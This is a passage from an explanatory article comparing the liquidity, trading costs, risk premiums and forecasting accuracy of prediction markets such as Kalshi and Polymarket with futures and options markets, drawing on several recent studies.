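Measuring spreads as a percentage of price also exaggerates the difference between prediction markets and shares. Suppose a $100 share moves by about $2 on an ordinary day, and a taker pays 5 cents more than the midpoint, or one-fortieth of a day's movement. A contract at 50 cents will end up 50 cents higher or lower, so a taker who pays 1 cent more than the midpoint pays one-fiftieth of its movement. The contract's spread is therefore no worse for someone who would otherwise hold the share for a day, but much worse for someone who would hold it for a year, since shares usually move much more over a year.

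Options on a share index allow a closer comparison, because a trader can combine two of them into something like a prediction market contract. Suppose a trader buys an option that pays the amount by which the S&P 500 ends above 7,000, and sells a similar option with a threshold of 7,005. If the index finishes at 7,005 or higher, the pair pays 5 points. At $100 per point, that is $500, the same as 500 ordinary YES contracts. If the pair costs $200, the implied probability is about 40%. But the trader has to pay the spread on both options. If each trade is $5 worse than the midpoint price, the extra cost is $10, or 2 cents per dollar of payout, which is twice the typical cost on Polymarket for contracts priced near 50 cents. A deep options market may therefore be no cheaper for a small bet on a single threshold, but a trader can make a thousand more of these bets at about the same cost per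 bet.

### Depth and price impact

The difference is much larger for big orders. According to CME Group's *Interest Rate futures & options Trading and liquidity review for 2025* (2026), trading 500 futures on ten-year US government bonds at once cost an average of 1.03 ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price move). That is about $8,000, or 0.016% of the $50 million face value of the bonds those futures cover.

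On Polymarket, Dubach found that the best bid and ask together held a median of 14% of the contracts within the first ten price levels, with the rest spread fairly evenly over the other nine. A trader who wanted seven times as many contracts as were available at the best ask would have to buy through nearly all ten levels. If the levels were a cent apart, the trader would pay an average of about 4 cents more than the best ask. Markets with ten times as much volume had about 2.6 times as much depth, after allowing for price, category and how long the market had existed.

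Contract counts are a poor way to compare exchanges because contracts differ so much in size. In October 2025, traders traded an average of 572,000 fed funds futures a day, according to CME Group (2025). These contracts settle on the average overnight rate at which banks lend to each other during a month, which the Fed steers. Each contract gains or loses about $42 for every hundredth of a percentage point change in that average, so a quarter-point surprise at the start of a month is worth about $1,040. Putting the same amount at stake on Kalshi would take about 1,040 contracts on the Fed's decision.

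*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) reports that Kalshi's busiest Fed meeting up to early 2026 drew close to 100 million contracts. By this conversion, that is about a sixth of one day's trading in fed funds futures. The conversion is rough, since the futures cover many months and a meeting late in a month has less effect on that month's average rate. Fed funds futures are also a small part of CME Group's business. Its customers traded 39.5 million contracts of all kinds a day in November 2026 (CME Group, 2026).

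Price impact is harder to compare, because estimates for Polymarket are unreliable unless they use blockchain records. Researchers who use Polymarket's live order-book feed have to guess whether the buyer or the seller accepted the other's offer. Dubach checked such guesses against the blockchain and found them right only 59% of the time, compared with 81% for a standard method on the Nasdaq stock exchange. In one week, replacing the guesses with the blockchain records reversed the sign of the estimated price impact in 15 of 25 markets.

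Risk.net, a trade publication, analyzed liquidity on Kalshi and Polymarket when their combined volume since launch was nearing $100 billion. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* reports patchy trading and high price impact in contracts on financial and economic events, the ones that compete most directly with futures and options.

### Why financial markets are deeper

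Many people trade interest-rate futures to protect themselves against rate changes rather than to predict them. A bank that has lent at fixed rates loses money if rates rise, so it buys protection and accepts a small average loss. In Kyle's model, such hedgers are uninformed traders, whose orders make a market deeper. Most of the uninformed money in prediction markets comes from people betting on sport.

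Hedgers are entering prediction markets slowly. Kalshi's head of institutional business said institutional volume had grown by 800% in six months, mostly in contracts tied to scheduled events such as monthly employment figures, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Institutional money is trickling into prediction markets, not flooding in*. Such fast growth is easier from a low base, and financial and economic contracts are still a tiny part of Kalshi's volume.

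Futures traders also need much less cash. They put down a deposit to cover likely losses over a short period, while a maker who offers 30,000 YES contracts at 42 cents must normally set aside the full $17,400 they could lose. Futures exchanges reduce the deposit further when a trader's positions offset each other. CME Group estimates that combining customers' swaps and futures in this way saved them an average of $8.4 billion in deposits each day in 2025.

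Market makers can also reduce their risk by taking offsetting positions. A dealer who has sold ten-year bond futures can buy five-year futures, or the bonds themselves, within seconds. If rates fall, the gain on the second position covers most of the loss on the first, so the dealer can keep posting large offers. A market maker in the stadium vote has no comparable way to offset a position, and usually has to keep the risk until settlement.

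Prediction markets have plenty of market makers, but these have far less money than the few firms that dominate share trading. Dubach calculated that the median Polymarket market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active makers, whereas a handful of high-speed firms account for about half of all trading in American shares. Risk.net's *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* reports that Jump Trading and Susquehanna were among a few such firms experimenting with prediction markets, while most stayed away because of patchy trading and legal uncertainty. The problem is partly circular, because large makers want volume before they commit money, and hedgers want depth before they bring volume.

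The lack of professionals matters most when prices move suddenly. The Full FX's *The Last Look…*, citing the data firm Kaiko, reports that offers on prediction markets tend to disappear during sharp moves in the assets those markets depend on, especially on weekends and holidays. A spread measured when the market is quiet may therefore understate the cost of trading when news arrives.

### Deep prices include payment for risk

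Even in a deep market, the price reflects more than how likely traders think an event is. People value an extra dollar more when they are short of money, so they will pay more than the expected payout for a contract that pays out in bad times.

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a recession is q, and that a dollar is worth k times as much to them in a recession as otherwise. A buyer at price p gains 1 − p if the recession comes and loses p if it doesn't. The contract is worth buying until

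q × k × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p, which gives p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

If q is 20% and k is 1.5, the price is 27 cents, even though nobody believes the chance is 27%. The extra 7 cents is a risk premium, which sellers demand because they would take the loss just when money is scarce. More trading won't remove it. For events that tend to happen in good times, k is below 1 and the price is below q.

A stadium vote has no such premium, because hardly anyone is richer or poorer overall if the council approves it. Most bets on a single company's results shouldn't have one either. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that investors can spread such risks over many companies and that the contracts last only about a week. Even an investor who demanded a return of 20% a year would pay 59.7 cents for a ten-day contract with a 60% chance of paying $1.

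Hedging may have distorted interest-rate options in 2025. Diercks and colleagues compared forecasts for the last quarter of that year and found that options on SOFR, another overnight interest rate, implied that no cut was the most likely outcome. Kalshi and fed funds futures implied that a cut was more likely, and respondents to the New York Fed's survey also gave cuts a higher probability than the options did. Part of the difference arose because SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points above the rate the Fed targets. The researchers think institutions may also have been buying protection against rates staying high, which would raise the price of that outcome even if nobody thought it more likely. Kalshi's smaller traders have less to hedge, so its price could be closer to their beliefs even though the market is thinner.

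The researchers found some evidence that risk premiums also led Kalshi's prices to overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment.

### Forecasts of interest rates and inflation

The same study tested whether Kalshi's thinner markets forecast worse. The table shows each forecast's average error, in percentage points, on the day of the Fed's decision or the data release. The benchmark for the Fed's rate is fed funds futures. For the other three, it is the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters. Each set of Kalshi contracts gives an average, a median and a most likely value.

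| | Benchmark | Kalshi average | Kalshi median | Kalshi most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Kalshi's perfect record on the Fed is less impressive than it looks. Diercks and colleagues say its lead over futures came from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. A futures price gives only an average. If the chances were 60% for a half-point cut and 40% for a quarter-point cut, the average would be a cut of 0.40 points, which is wrong whichever cut the Fed makes. The most likely outcome would be a half-point cut, which is what the Fed did. When the researchers compared Kalshi's average with the futures average,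 the two had the same typical error.

The samples are also small. The data begin in 2022 and the Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covers only about 30 decisions and fewer than 50 monthly releases. Kalshi's lead on inflation was only weakly significant for the median and most likely value. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were similar to those in the New York Fed's survey of market participants, even though Kalshi's prices update continuously and the survey comes out only about once every six weeks.

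The researchers warn that contracts on extreme outcomes often traded so little that their prices were out of date. Up to June 2025, volume on individual interest-rate contracts ranged from a single contract to more than three million. When nobody traded a contract on a given day, the researchers used its last traded price. They also tried the midpoint of the bid and ask, but this made the forecasts worse, probably because spreads on unlikely outcomes were sometimes very wide. Forecasts from the full set of contracts can therefore be good even when several individual prices are nearly meaningless.

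Such contracts were traded before Kalshi offered them. In 2005, Refet Gürkaynak and Justin Wolfers studied Economic Derivatives, a market that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank had developed for institutions to trade on upcoming economic data. The market later closed, even though its forecasts were close to those of surveys, its probabilities were well calibrated, and risk premiums seemed to have little effect.

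### Company earnings

In September 2025, Polymarket began offering contracts on whether a company's quarterly profit per share would exceed analysts' average forecast. These markets were small, with a median volume of about $14,000, and their prices changed in only 6% of the minutes they were open. A day before the announcement, the side priced above 50 cents was right for 77% of 294 contracts, compared with 62% for analysts, according to Gómez-Cram and colleagues. Gómez-Cram later put the market's figure at 78% (*How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*).

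The comparison overstates the market's skill, because companies often guide analysts towards forecasts that are easy to beat, and 74% of the companies in the sample beat them. Someone who always bet on a beat would have been right almost as often as the market. The published percentages imply that the market was right and this strategy wrong on about 32 contracts, while the reverse was true of about 21. Luck could explain that difference. A week before the announcement, the market was right only 68% of the time.

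The analysts' 62% is also based on changes in their forecasts rather than the forecasts themselves. The researchers counted analysts as predicting a beat if they raised their forecasts after the contract opened, and a miss if they lowered them. An analyst who trimmed a forecast from $1.30 to $1.28 would be counted as predicting a miss, but may still expect the company to beat a target of $1.25. Only 171 contracts had such a change in forecasts.

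The prices did contain information, though. Companies whose contracts traded below 50 cents missed the target about 60% of the time, compared with 26% overall. Prices also tended to move before analysts revised their forecasts. On October 2, 2025, Tesla announced better-than-expected sales, and the price of its contract rose from 44 cents to 68 within 12 minutes and to 80 within an hour. Tesla then missed its earnings target. Even a small market can respond quickly to news that is public and easy to interpret, but its response may be wrong.

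### Prices copied from deeper markets

Kalshi's success in forecasting the Fed may owe a lot to futures traders. CME Group calculates probabilities from fed funds futures and publishes them as FedWatch. If Kalshi's price is 80 cents and FedWatch gives 90%, a trader can buy on Kalshi without knowing anything about monetary policy. Market makers can also program their offers to follow the futures.

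Prices for the next Fed meeting generally stay close together, but not always. In June 2026, Kalshi, Polymarket and futures all implied a chance of about 99% that the Fed would leave rates unchanged that week, according to Allium's *Prediction markets price the Fed almost exactly like Wall Street* (2026). *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that before the July meeting, futures gave two-thirds odds of no change, while Kalshi's price was up to 10 points higher. The Fed left rates unchanged, which favours Kalshi's price but doesn't prove that it was the better forecast.

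Further ahead, the gaps are larger and harder to interpret. *Pricing the Fed* (Armani, 2026) found that about five months before the April 2026 meeting, prediction markets were 20 cents above FedWatch on "no change". By the day before the decision, the gap had shrunk to less than a cent. But the two numbers described different events: the contracts paid out if the Fed made no change at that meeting, while FedWatch estimated the chance that rates would be at a certain level afterwards. If there is a 30% chance of a cut in January and no chance of a change at any other meeting, "no change in April" is certain, but the chance that rates will still be at today's level is only 70%.

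Allium's figures for September 2026 have a similar complication. In June, the prediction markets put the chance of a cut by September at 13% to 15%, while Allium put the chance implied by futures near zero. The futures implied an average rise of 0.07 percentage points, which would also fit a 14% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 42% chance of a quarter-point rise. The futures price alone therefore doesn't rule out the prediction markets' estimate. But traders had exchanged only about $11,000 on Polymarket's September contracts, so few people had tested that estimate.

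Bitcoin allows a cleaner test because options exist on the same price thresholds. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compared three Polymarket contracts from 2023 with options on the exchange Binance. Polymarket's price was on average 6.3 cents higher than the options implied. In the contract with the most data, on whether Bitcoin would end September above $27,000, Polymarket's price averaged 40 cents, against 35 cents implied by the options. A typical gap in that contract halved in about four hours. The gaps were widest for long shots and for contracts with more time left.

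The options market pulled Polymarket's prices towards its own, but slowly and incompletely. Trading costs explain some of this. Portnaya estimates them at about 4 cents in the September contract. A simulated strategy of betting on the gaps made a profit, but it could have been due to luck. The size of Polymarket's error is also uncertain. The average gap was 11 cents instead of 6.3 when measured against options from another exchange, Deribit, so the benchmark could be several cents out. Portnaya treats the contracts and options as identical, but the options matched with the two end-of-August contracts expired on September 1. Polymarket was also much smaller in 2023 than it is now.

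If a thin market mostly copies a deep one, its accuracy doesn't show that its own traders know much, and it may not be as accurate on subjects where there is nothing to copy. But Kalshi's traders don't copy perfectly. When the Fed signalled in July 2024 that it was likely to cut rates, futures moved sharply, while Kalshi's average forecast adjusted more gradually. In early April 2025, Kalshi's forecast for June fell less than the other forecasts, and later events proved it right.

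### Events with no deeper market

Many events have only a partial equivalent in financial markets. Suppose one company has offered $50 a share for another, and a regulator must approve the deal. The target's shares trade at $47, and investors think they would fall to $35 if the regulator refused. The implied chance of approval is (47 − 35) / (50 − 35), or 80%. The share price may come from a very deep market, but the probability also depends on the guess of $35. If the shares would fall to $30 instead, the chance is 85%. A contract on the approval would avoid that guess, and traders could use the share price to check whether the contract's price was roughly right.

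Diercks and colleagues know of no market forecasts for economic growth or unemployment apart from those on prediction markets. Traders can still look at surveys, and Kalshi's unemployment forecasts just before a release were about as accurate as the consensus in Bloomberg's survey. The traders may have reached that accuracy independently or by drawing on the survey.

Kaiko thinks prediction markets have the most promise for unusual events that traditional markets don't cover well, such as China reversing its ban on Bitcoin, according to The Full FX. A forecast is more valuable where no other exists. But market makers have nothing to hedge these contracts with, and traders have no deeper market, such as futures, to check the price against.
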